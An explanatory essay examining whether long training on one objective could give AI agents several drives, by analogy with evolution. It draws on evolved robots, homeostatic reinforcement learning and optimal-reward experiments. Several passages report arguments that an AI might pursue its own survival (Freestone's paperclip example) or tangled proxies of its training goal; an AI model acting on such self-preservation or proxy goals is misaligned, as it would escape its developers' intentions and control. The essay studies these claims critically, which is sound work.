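# Can drives emerge from a single objective through long training? The comparison between AI training and evolution

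## What is being claimed, and what would count as a drive?

Natural selection favours only what gets reproduced, yet it produced animals with hunger, fear, curiosity and attachment. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that an AI agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, could likewise develop several motivations that nobody put there if it were trained for long enough on one simple objective. Others answer that training differs from evolution in the respects that gave animals their motives. The dispute matters for AI safety because, if the inference is sound, developers do not determine an agent's motivations by choosing its objective.

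The base objective is the single criterion by which a process selects or adjusts agents. For animals it is reproduction, and for programs it is a numerical score. A drive is a lasting internal tendency to seek or avoid something across many situations, whether or not the agent understands how it serves the base objective. For example, hunger makes a fox look for food in both forests and suburbs, and the fox need not know that eating helps it reproduce.

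### Selection, gradient descent and reward

Natural selection requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1978 in a formulation that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which inherit their long legs, so the trait spreads over the generations. This process requires no foresight, and the wolves don't have to want descendants. Biologists define fitness as expected reproductive success; inclusive fitness also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives.

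Engineers can run a similar cycle on machines. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada did so with a wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, which came to seek a charging point although nobody had told it to. A small neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections, controlled the wheels, and the robot's "genome" listed the strengths of those connections. A computer tried each genome on the robot, made more copies of the better ones, recombined them in pairs and added small random changes. The score at each step was V(1 − i), where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, so a robot scored best by moving fast and keeping away from walls. A full simulated battery lasted 50 steps, and a black patch of floor under a lamp in one corner of the arena refilled it at once. A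 life could last at most 150 steps.

The formula contains no term for the battery or the corner. But the computer summed the score over a robot's whole life and divided it by 150, so a robot that never recharged could earn at most a third of the theoretical maximum. After 240 generations, which took ten days, the best robot crossed the arena at nearly full speed and returned to the corner with about a tenth of its charge left.

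Most AI training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a single network instead of selecting among a population whose members reproduce and compete. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network does. For each parameter (an adjustable number in the network), the method calculates the slope of the loss, which is how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, ∇L is the list of slopes and η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times on the same network.

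Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a score when there are no right answers to copy. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which the agent receives an observation and outputs an action at each step, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal. Training, often by gradient descent, makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to a high total reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, received a reward of 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Trained on that reward alone, it developed new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead.

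Silver and colleagues conjecture that in a rich enough world, a single reward would produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. Their claim is about abilities, not wants. Their example is a squirrel whose only reward is satiation, and which therefore needs perception, memory, planning and some ability to mislead others about where its nuts are. But the squirrel starts out with hunger, and we still need to explain how a process that selects only for offspring produces hunger. In AI research, an engineer provides the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or action. For animals, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, the explanation has to go back to evolution. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that because nature defines no reward function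 for organisms, evolution must have given them preferences of some kind.

### The argument in steps

The inference from animals to AI is an argument by analogy. Its steps are listed below, each with the findings that would count for or against it.

1. **One criterion shaped animals.** Selection keeps the heritable variants that leave more copies. The step weakens if the variety of circumstances did the real work, since what counts as fit differs from place to place and shifts as rivals change. "One criterion" would then be a label for thousands of local tests. Floreano and Mondada themselves side with those who regard fitness as a characteristic of the individual and its environment, which may change with time.

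2. **The process gave animals many motivations.** Separate mechanisms for hunger and fear would support this, as would animals that go on pursuing food or sex where it does nothing for reproduction. A finding that the many motives are one motive in disguise would undermine it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a candidate: empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. The idea behind it was to unify drives as different as accumulating money and keeping a good blood sugar level.

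3. **AI training also optimises one criterion.** Formally this is true, since the score is one number. But one number can be a weighted mixture of several objectives, as Silver and colleagues note. If a robot earns points for speed and more points for a full battery, its interest in charging comes from the engineer and has not emerged. Even V(1 − i) has two parts, speed and distance from walls, so only the charging counts as new.

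4. **What AI training shares with selection is what produced the motivations.** Advocates often leave this premise unstated, and most of the dispute is about it. Drives in simulated creatures would show that biology is not essential: the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes agents that came to gather resources over long distances without any explicit goal or reward. Drives in networks that never breed or compete would support the premise more directly. If drives turned up only where agents reproduce and die, it would fail. *The Selfish Machine* cites Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun for the view that AIs, not being products of natural selection, have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance.

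5. **So, with enough training, AI agents will acquire many motivations too.** The direct evidence would be an agent trained on one bare score that shows several tendencies outlasting their usefulness, and more of them as training lengthens. The opposite finding would be that longer and more varied training brings the agent closer to the score itself and wears the side-motives away.

A single clear case would show that AI agents *can* acquire drives in this way, but the conclusion that they *will* needs much more support. Bacteria have been under selection for longer than foxes have without becoming curious, so duration alone cannot be sufficient.

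Advocates differ in how much they claim. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a fairly cautious case. It says evolution could in principle have given people one overriding drive for descendants and let them seek food only for that purpose, but "instead, evolution instilled us with a separate desire for hot meals". The page also argues that wanting things doggedly is useful even when the thing wanted does not quite match the task. The forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* predicts that a trained AI would likewise pursue "a tangled web of correlates" of its training goal. These correlates are proxies, meaning things that are easier to detect than the base objective and that accompanied it during training or evolution, as sweetness accompanied nutrition.

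The online essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a stronger claim, that "what begin as means under selection harden into ends", and that the highest of these ends is intelligence itself. It argues against a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. Bostrom (2012) defends the thesis, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The essay accepts that such minds are logically possible but denies that they would survive competition. It lists results that would count against its claim, including capable models that keep their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes.

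Freestone, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes furthest and describes self-perpetuation as the "'final' or perhaps only goal". Freestone argues that whatever fails to keep itself going disappears before it can achieve anything else, so an AI tasked with making paperclips should put its own survival first. Freestone admits that the premise is tautological. The view is also hard to reconcile with the argument in steps, because it treats an animal's many motivations as derived from one.

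### Ultimate and proximate causes

Whether Freestone is right depends on which of two kinds of explanation is meant. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate questions, about how a mechanism works, from ultimate questions, about why organisms came to be the way they are. For a behaviour, the proximate cause is what moves the animal now, and the ultimate cause is the reason selection favoured it. Nesse (2018) recounts in *Tinbergen's four questions* that Mayr later recommended "evolutionary" instead of "ultimate" because of the older word's associations. "Ultimate" suggests a hidden purpose behind the visible one.

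Mayr's example was a warbler that flew south from his New Hampshire porch one night in August. It left because its ancestors had migrated and reproduced successfully. But as *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains Mayr's view, the bird need not have reproduction, or anything else, as a goal. Salge and colleagues apply the distinction to curiosity. In their account, selection favours the mechanism because it raises inclusive fitness on average, and the mechanism then causes the behaviour, even when changed circumstances make that behaviour harmful to the animal.

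The charging robot also has both kinds of cause. The ultimate cause of its trips to the corner is that robots whose genomes led them there ran for up to three times as long, and those genomes left more copies. The proximate cause is in the robot's network, where Floreano and Mondada found that one of the five internal units stayed quiet for most of a run and became steadily more active once the battery was low, until the robot reached the corner.

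Freestone's claim is close to a truism as an account of ultimate causes in living things. It does not imply that anything inside the warbler or the robot aims at survival. Applying the claim to AI also requires a further premise, because a program that sorts invoices persists for as long as its owners find it useful, whether or not it does anything to preserve itself. Freestone nearly grants this by holding that people are safe from rogue AI as long as an AI's tasks are unrelated to its own survival and reproduction.

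For a trained network, the score corresponds to the ultimate cause, and a high score does not determine the proximate cause. The companion page *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* gives the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. Many different collections of drives would produce that behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

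### Three senses of emergence

"A drive to charge emerged" can therefore describe three quite different machines.

The first machine only behaves in a way that serves the need, like a robot that follows the walls and happens to roll over the charger once a lap. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a similar case in simulation. Controllers steered a body in a virtual dish. Each controller had an internal clock that ran down twenty times more slowly near food, and mutated copies of surviving controllers replaced those whose time ran out. In one world, the winning solution was a nearly constant backward push. Together with a weak built-in guidance signal, this push held the body just inside the feeding zone. A fixed push without sensor input had the same effect. When Shkolnikov let the food move while the guidance signal went stale, the solution no longer worked reliably.

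In the second machine, charging is an instrumental goal, one that the agent pursues only as a means to something else. For example, a delivery robot with a planner may go to the charger only because it has worked out that it cannot make more deliveries without charge.

The third machine has charging as a terminal goal, so it wants to charge as an end in itself. Human eating is like this. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that people do not eat as part of a plot to have more children.

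All three machines look alike while the charger stays put and charging pays. Two changes separate them.

| Why the agent goes to the charger | The charger moves | Charging stops helping, and the agent can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour merely serves the need | It misses the charger | It repeats the old movements |
| Charging is an instrumental goal | It finds a new way there | It stops going |
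| Charging is a terminal goal | It finds a new way there | It still goes, even at some cost |

The observer has to make the second change without further training, since enough retraining could remove any of these behaviours. The agent also needs a fair chance to find out that charging has become useless. Otherwise, an agent that charges only as a means to an end, but has outdated beliefs, will look like one that values charging for its own sake.

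In a related test, Floreano and Mondada placed the robot at four points equally far from the corner, once with a full battery and once with about six steps of charge left. With a full battery it avoided the corner, and with a low one it drove straight there. When they switched off the lamp, the robot ended its run circling in the middle of the arena, which they took as a probable search for the light. These results rule out a fixed routine that ignores the battery. They do not show whether reaching the corner was an instrumental or a terminal goal, because even a terminal drive can subside while the need is met, as hunger does after a meal.

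The deciding experiment would give the robot unlimited running time while its battery sensor still read "low". The robot would almost certainly go to the corner anyway, because its connections did not change during its life and nothing in the analysis of its five internal units suggests that it could represent the link between charging, running time and score. Charging is terminal for the robot in the thin sense that its network contains no further aim that charging serves. Selection left the robot with a tendency that depends on an internal state, much as hunger does. The robot did not arrive at this tendency by reasoning, although Floreano and Mondada speak of "sub-goals created by the agent itself".

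It is less clear how far that tendency extends. A drive has to hold across many situations, and when Floreano and Mondada put obstacles in the arena from the start of evolution, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) describe the homing robot as an example of an evolved adaptive behaviour, which is safer than saying that the robot wants to reach the charger.

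Shkolnikov defines drive more broadly, as the control influence that determines whether current behaviour continues, stops or changes, with no need for a goal represented inside the system. Shkolnikov also concedes that survival in the dish still acts as a fitness criterion on the population. Drives are easy to find under so broad a definition, but finding them is little evidence of whether an AI would keep seeking something after doing so stopped being useful. The analogy with animals depends on that persistence, because people kept their appetite for sex after inventing contraception.

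## How did selection for reproduction produce hunger, fear and the wish for standing?

Squirrels bury nuts in autumn and eat them in winter, when other food is scarce. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this habit to explain how selection can build a drive in an animal that knows nothing of reproduction. Long ago, many squirrels starved in winter before they could mate in spring. A few squirrels had a slight urge to hide nuts because of chance differences in their genes. They survived the winter a little more often, and their young inherited the urge.

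A small survival advantage is enough to make an urge common. Suppose that one squirrel in a thousand has the urge to hoard, passes it to all its young, and survives the winter 5% more often than the others. The ratio of hoarders to non-hoarders grows by 5% each generation, and hoarders make up half the population after about 142 generations.

Squirrels may not know that hoarding leads to having food later. The companion page mentions a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they had hidden, mostly, it seems, because they forgot where the nuts were. That is weak evidence, since an animal with a plan can also forget. Beavers provide better evidence, because they plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that people have silenced. They respond to the sound that normally accompanies a leak much more than to the leak itself.

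Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote the book with Nate Soares, had made the general point in his 2007 essays, especially *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title adapts a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. On this view, an organism carries out the behaviours that worked for its ancestors rather than calculating which behaviour would leave the most descendants now. One of his examples was taste. A liking for sugar and fat led people to calories when calories were scarce, and it persisted when they became plentiful.

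Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection produced a taste for sugar rather than a wish for nutrition because animals had to eat long before any of them could reason about food. A gene that connects sweetness to an existing reward system can help an animal with a very simple brain. A wish for nutrition would take genes for the concept of health, for knowing which flavours go with healthy food, and for tying this knowledge to preferences. By the time people could reason about nutrition, they already had appetites. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people's knowledge now sometimes overrides those appetites, but it has not replaced them. This explains why proxies such as the taste for sugar came first, but whether they still benefit an animal that can reason is a question for formal models.

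### Hunger as distance from a set point

An animal driven only by a liking for sweetness would eat without limit. Hunger also depends on the state of the body. It is part of homeostasis, which keeps variables such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow bounds. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define reward in terms of this regulation in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*.

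They describe the body at time t as a list of numbers, H(t) = (h₁, h₂, …, h_N), one for each regulated variable. Each variable has a set point h*, its ideal value. The need of the moment is the distance between the body's state and the set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Keramati and Gutkin call this distance "drive", which is narrower than a drive in the sense of a lasting tendency. If an action changes the body by K, for example by adding glucose, its reward is the reduction in distance:

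r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents n and m control the shape of the function. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes that it is ordinary straight-line distance when n = m = 2. Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to match what animals do. If n = 4 and m = 2, D for a single need is the square of the shortfall. A meal of 2 units is then worth 10² − 8² = 36 to an animal 10 units short of energy, 12 to an animal 4 units short, and −4 to an animal that is full. If the animal 4 units short of energy is also 10 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 1.2. Real animals show both effects. Rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

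Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that seeks such rewards keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future, meaning that it counts a reward t steps away at only γᵗ of its value, with γ below 1. In discrete steps the proof is short. Let R be the discounted sum of all future rewards and S the discounted sum of all future distances from the set point. Substituting the definition of reward into R gives

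R = D(H₀) − (1 − γ)S

where H₀ is the state in which the animal starts. Nothing the animal does can change D(H₀), so whatever behaviour makes R largest makes S smallest. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way would cancel, and only the first and last states would count. A detour through a near-fatal fever would then cost nothing so long as the animal recovered.

These formulas contain no term for reproduction, but Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and exponents as quantities for evolution to adjust. Selection can determine the set points, and the animal can learn during its life which actions bring it closer to them. This lets a few inborn quantities support much behaviour that no gene specifies.

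Digestion is slow, but an animal needs to learn at once whether a mouthful was worth having. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and smell supply an estimate of K, and that the brain uses this estimate as a proxy when it computes reward. They test this against an experiment in which thirsty animals could press a key for water. Animals that received the water in the mouth learned to press the key. Those that received it through a tube into the stomach showed no interest in the key, although the water met the same need. Animals also seek saccharin, which has no calories, presumably because its sweetness makes the estimate too high. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez et al., 2023) applies the same model to salt, where the response of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning, varies with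 both bodily need and taste.

The model explains overeating less well. Keramati and Gutkin give very tasty food an extra reward T that does not depend on need, and simulated agents that eat such food settle above their set point. But they added T because real animals overeat, so the simulation shows only that the model can be adjusted to fit overeating.

Combining hunger, thirst and cold into one number, as the formula does, doesn't necessarily make them one motive. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon accept that a fixed formula can collapse several needs into one score. But they argue that the needs remain separate, because bodily variables have lethal limits and each need therefore works more like a limit to respect than a quantity to maximise. They show that no single reward, maximised on average, can in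 general represent a goal such as "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget". Even without that argument, the needs have different sensors and different remedies, and drinking, for example, does not relieve a shortage of glucose.

### Fear, company and money

Hunger can work by correcting a deviation after it occurs, because an animal can be hungry many times and learn from it. Fear has to respond to signs of harm before the harm arrives, because an animal that waits until a predator wounds it may not survive to learn from the attack.

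In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch how this ability could have developed in stages. Pain probably began as a reflex that jerked a limb away from damage, perhaps without involving a brain. Later animals had a central signal meaning roughly "don't do that again", and the body's heat and cold sensors became connected to it. Later still, animals could predict the signal, so just thinking of an action that would trigger it felt bad. This sequence is a reconstruction, but living animals do use learned predictions to regulate their bodies. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers injected animals with ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each day after the same cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without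 the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

Emotions apply to a wider range of situations than a reflex does. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that human emotions come mostly from mammalian ancestors, with a little tuning among early humans. He said they remain useful in a changed world because they are simple. He recalled reading about a man who had lost all emotion through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, the part of some reinforcement learning systems that estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A single case recalled from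 memory is not enough to establish the comparison.

Social motives do not follow automatically from bodily ones, at least in the simulations that Yoshida and Man (2025) report in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. One agent, the Possessor, could eat or pass food to a Partner that had no other supply. Each had an energy level that was either high or low, and a high level had a one-in-ten chance of dropping at each step. A run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row. When the Possessor learned only from its own energy, it rarely passed food. Letting it observe the Partner's energy made no real difference. It began to share when Yoshida and Man changed its need to

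D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

so that the Partner's hunger counted as half a hunger of its own. If the Possessor could also observe the Partner's level, it passed food mainly when the Partner was low. Information about another's need was therefore not enough, and the agent also had to have a stake in it. Yoshida and Man supplied that stake by hand, whereas in animals selection would have had to supply it.

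People and animals also learn to value things that do not themselves reduce hunger, such as money or a light that comes on before food arrives. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by ordinary reward learning, in which value passes from food to whatever predicts it. Yoshida and colleagues mention a different proposal, by Juechems and Summerfield, that people set themselves financial goals which then work like set points. Someone who already has plenty should lose interest in getting more money if they value it only as a predictor of comfort, but should keep going if they have a financial set point they have not yet reached.

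The layers are a convenient way to order the drives, but drives in different layers can affect one another. Yoshida and colleagues cite animal studies in which hunger changed social, parental and self-protective behaviour through shared brain circuits.

### Sutskever's puzzle

Sutskever told Patel that he found it "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". Desire for food is the easy case, because the nose has sensors for the chemicals in a smell and genes can connect those sensors to the dopamine neurons. No sensor detects social standing, so to know that a colleague thinks less of them, a person has to combine words, faces and memories, using concepts that form only as the brain learns. This leaves the question of how a genome can attach a reward to a concept that does not exist at birth and that will sit in a different set of neurons in each person.

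Sutskever considered and rejected the idea that a genome might attach reward to activity at a fixed location in the brain. The idea relies on brain regions lying in roughly the same place from person to person. Patel doubted it because other senses take over the visual areas in people born blind. Sutskever added the stronger objection that in people who lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood, all the usual regions form in the remaining half.

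The concern for standing is puzzling only if it is inborn. If children simply learned that food and comfort follow approval, approval would gain value the way money does. Sutskever strongly believes the concern is inborn, and he points out that it is very reliable, even among people with unusual mental conditions. This supports his view but doesn't settle it, because nearly every child depends on other people and so could learn to value their approval.

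### Byrnes's answer

A month later, in another of Patel's interviews, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research, said he thought a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, essentially answered Sutskever's question. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing almost nothing, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix the circuits of the steering subsystem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares learned knowledge to a huge number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Some of those entries have to set off inborn reactions, but genes can't specify in advance which ones.

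Marblestone explained the proposed mechanism with a spider:

1. The steering subsystem has crude senses of its own. A part of the midbrain called the superior colliculus can detect something small, dark and fast that is moving towards the body, and an inborn circuit produces a flinch.
2. Elsewhere, a group of neurons learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Byrnes calls such a group a Thought Assessor. Its inputs come from the learning subsystem, and each real flinch, or its absence, corrects the prediction.
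3. Inputs that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade. Among the helpful ones are whichever neurons have come to represent spiders.
4. Those neurons are also active when somebody says the word. "There's a spider on your back" now sets off the prediction, and with it the old reaction, although no spider is in sight.

The genome only has to supply a crude detector, a reaction and a learner that predicts the reaction. The learner then finds the concept of a spider, so the genome doesn't have to. The wish for standing would work the same way, starting from inborn responses to things like faces, eye contact and friendliness. Marblestone's example was his own embarrassment at the thought that the AI researcher Yann LeCun might hear him explain LeCun's ideas badly on a podcast. Humans evolved before podcasts existed, but a learner that predicts shame can learn that podcasts may cause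 it.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, sets out the evidence. Birdsong bears most directly on the puzzle. A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these signals. Genes cannot specify what a particular tutor will sing, so the bird's reward depends on something it first had to learn. But matching a remembered song is a much simpler standard than being well thought of.

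Other findings support parts of the theory. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that much of the genome's detail specifies inborn circuits, although those regions also manage hormones and body temperature and would need specialised cells on almost any theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, as one would expect if each predictor had its own teaching signal. Catherine Dulac's laboratory traced a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and leads the animal to seek company, so loneliness in mice works rather like hunger. However, a mouse can detect a companion by touch or smell, so this case resembles the one Sutskever considers easy.

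Yoshida and Man simulated a link of this general kind. In a further experiment, the Possessor could not observe its Partner's energy, only an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from the energy level. The Possessor had the same network, so it could learn to read expressions by comparing its own expression with its own energy level, then apply what it had learned to the Partner. As its reading improved, it began to share. An inborn need can thus take its input from a learned detector, trained with the agent's own bodily state as the correct answer. However, Yoshida and Man wrote the rule that connected the detector to the need, and a genome might not be able to specify such a rule.

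Nobody has yet shown that human concern for standing arises in this way. Marblestone called the theory "very speculative" in the interview, and he writes in the essay that its details are far from validated. The least certain part is the inborn response that a predictor of standing would learn to predict. Byrnes suggests a "compassion / spite circuit" around a few hypothesised groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and *Social drives 1* divides its output into four kinds of reward. In his account, one of these, Approval Reward, is the main source of the wish for prestige. In a discussion under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes the wish for dominance to a different drive, which would explain why some sociopaths care little for approval but still want to dominate others. If so, the wish for standing consists of at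 least two drives. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argued that a reward for approval can keep people enforcing an existing norm, but that some other motive must have started the enforcement.

### Did the human drives have to turn out this way?

According to Marblestone, the learning parts of squirrel and human brains have much the same structure, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other. He attributes the difference to the inborn signals that direct the learning. Beavers may have a reward for picking up sticks, and birds whose parents feed them have one for staying close to a parent. On this account, a species' drives reflect its way of life and would have been different if its history had been different.

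In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what a drive accomplishes from how an animal accomplishes it. Any agent that has to act in an unfamiliar world benefits from gathering information. A raccoon fiddles with a sealed container out of curiosity, and people also enjoy being curious and admire it in others. Another kind of mind could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and investigate when that justifies the effort. It could notice that odd things have often turned out to matter, and decide to investigate every strange squawk, but discoloured patches of ground only when doing so takes little effort. Instead of getting bored, it could calculate when to stop trying new options and settle on the best one found. Humour is a harder case for anyone who thinks human drives were inevitable, since scientists still disagree about what it was for.

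These thought experiments show that other arrangements are possible, but not how often selection or training would produce them. The frequency probably differs between layers. Floreano and Mondada's robot had only five internal units and still evolved a tendency to recharge, and anything that runs down and can refill itself would benefit from a similar tendency. The wish for standing is useful only to an animal that lives among others who remember how it behaved. The evidence from animals therefore gives more reason to expect some drive towards resources in an artificial agent than pride or humour.

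Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would most likely rely on calculation alone to decide when to gather information, and that one that started with a drive like curiosity might replace it with something more efficient. This view is in tension with their account of the squirrel, in which drives form early because the ability to reason develops late. They allow that today's language models may have come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. It is hard to judge from the human case what an agent would do with such drives once it could reason about them, because people, who kept their curiosity, have never been able to remove it.

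## Why would one objective be better served by several drives?

Imagine an animal that leaves two offspring if it survives for ten days and none if it dies sooner. Each day it can eat, which gives it a 95% chance of surviving the day, or idle, which gives it an 80% chance. It should eat every day. But suppose it values only offspring and can think only one day ahead. The births come after the tenth day, so it never foresees them. Eating and idling seem equally pointless to it, and it chooses at random. It then has an average chance of 87.5% of surviving each day, and about a 26% chance of surviving all ten.

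Selection could improve this animal's prospects by extending its foresight far enough that it can anticipate the births from the first day. It could instead make eating rewarding in itself, without changing the animal's foresight. Either change would lead the animal to eat every day.

| How far the animal sees | What it values | Chance of surviving ten days | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
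| One day | Offspring | 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Sees the births during the last five days | Offspring | 0.875⁵ × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Ten days | Offspring | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 | 1.20 |
| One day | Offspring and eating | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 | 1.20 |

A drive to eat therefore adds about 0.67 offspring for the animal with the shortest foresight, 0.40 for the one that foresees the births from halfway through, and none for the one that foresees them from the start.

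### The optimal reward problem

The example assumes that eating is the right thing to reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the choice of reward itself the problem to solve. They start with a learning agent A, a range of environments E that occur with probabilities P, and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. They give the agent a reward function r, place it in a random environment and let it learn there. F then scores the agent's history h. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner gets the highest score on average, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote in 2010 as

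r* = arg max over r of E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r),E⟩} [F(h)]

The agent learns only from r, not directly from F. One candidate for r copies fitness, so the optimal reward can't do worse than that copy. Whether it does better depends on the agent and its world.

In the hungry-thirsty experiment of 2009, it did better. The agent lived in a grid of 36 squares divided by barriers, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from one life to the next. Eating relieved hunger for a single time step and earned one point of fitness. Drinking earned nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a one-in-ten chance at each step. The agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, in lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned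 a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, and while it was hungry, its reward was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best hunger-only reward had some penalty of this kind. When the penalty was too large, agents drank enough but did not eat often enough. The best reward penalises thirst only while the agent is hungry. Just after a meal, it gives a higher reward for being thirsty, as the bottom row shows, but such moments were so rare that Singh and colleagues ignored them.

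An agent rewarded only for satisfying hunger can also learn to value water because water leads to food, much as people learn to value money. But it has to learn this again in every life. The thirst penalty builds in the fact that drinking helps, which is true in all the environments, and leaves the agent to learn where the water is. This extra reward helps because the agent's life is short. Singh and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that a simple fitness-based reward could lead to the best behaviour if the agent had unlimited time, an unchanging world and a learning method sure to find the best solution.

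Another experiment produced something like play. The food was in two boxes, and the agent could take it only in the step after opening a box, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 in most situations but −0.01 when a box had just become half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so when food appeared they already knew how to get it. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

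Engineers often speed up learning by adding hints, called shaping rewards, whose influence fades as the agent learns. These hints do not change which behaviour is best in the end. A hint to open boxes might have faded before the boxes contained anything. The optimal reward for opening boxes lasted for the agent's whole life, which makes it more like a drive.

These experiments show that a second drive can help achieve a single objective, but they don't show that selection would produce one. Singh and colleagues chose which features the reward could depend on, then searched the possible combinations by computer. Simulations in which reward functions evolve in a population test whether selection would produce a second drive.

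### What the extra rewards make up for

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced the benefit of extra rewards to the agent's limits. They simulated a bird in a grid of nine squares that formed three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and after the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues let its reward include a bonus of 1 − 1/c for repeating an action it had last taken in the same square c steps earlier. The bonus works like curiosity because it is close to 1 for actions the bird has not tried in that square for a long time.

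When a bird could not plan far enough ahead to reach the worm, the bonus made it search the corridors systematically instead of moving about at random. In some cases the best reward helped the bird as much as planning two steps further ahead. The benefit disappeared at a planning depth of eight steps, which was always enough to reach a worm, and at a depth of zero, because a bird that does no planning cannot use any reward. Extra rewards therefore helped most at intermediate levels of ability.

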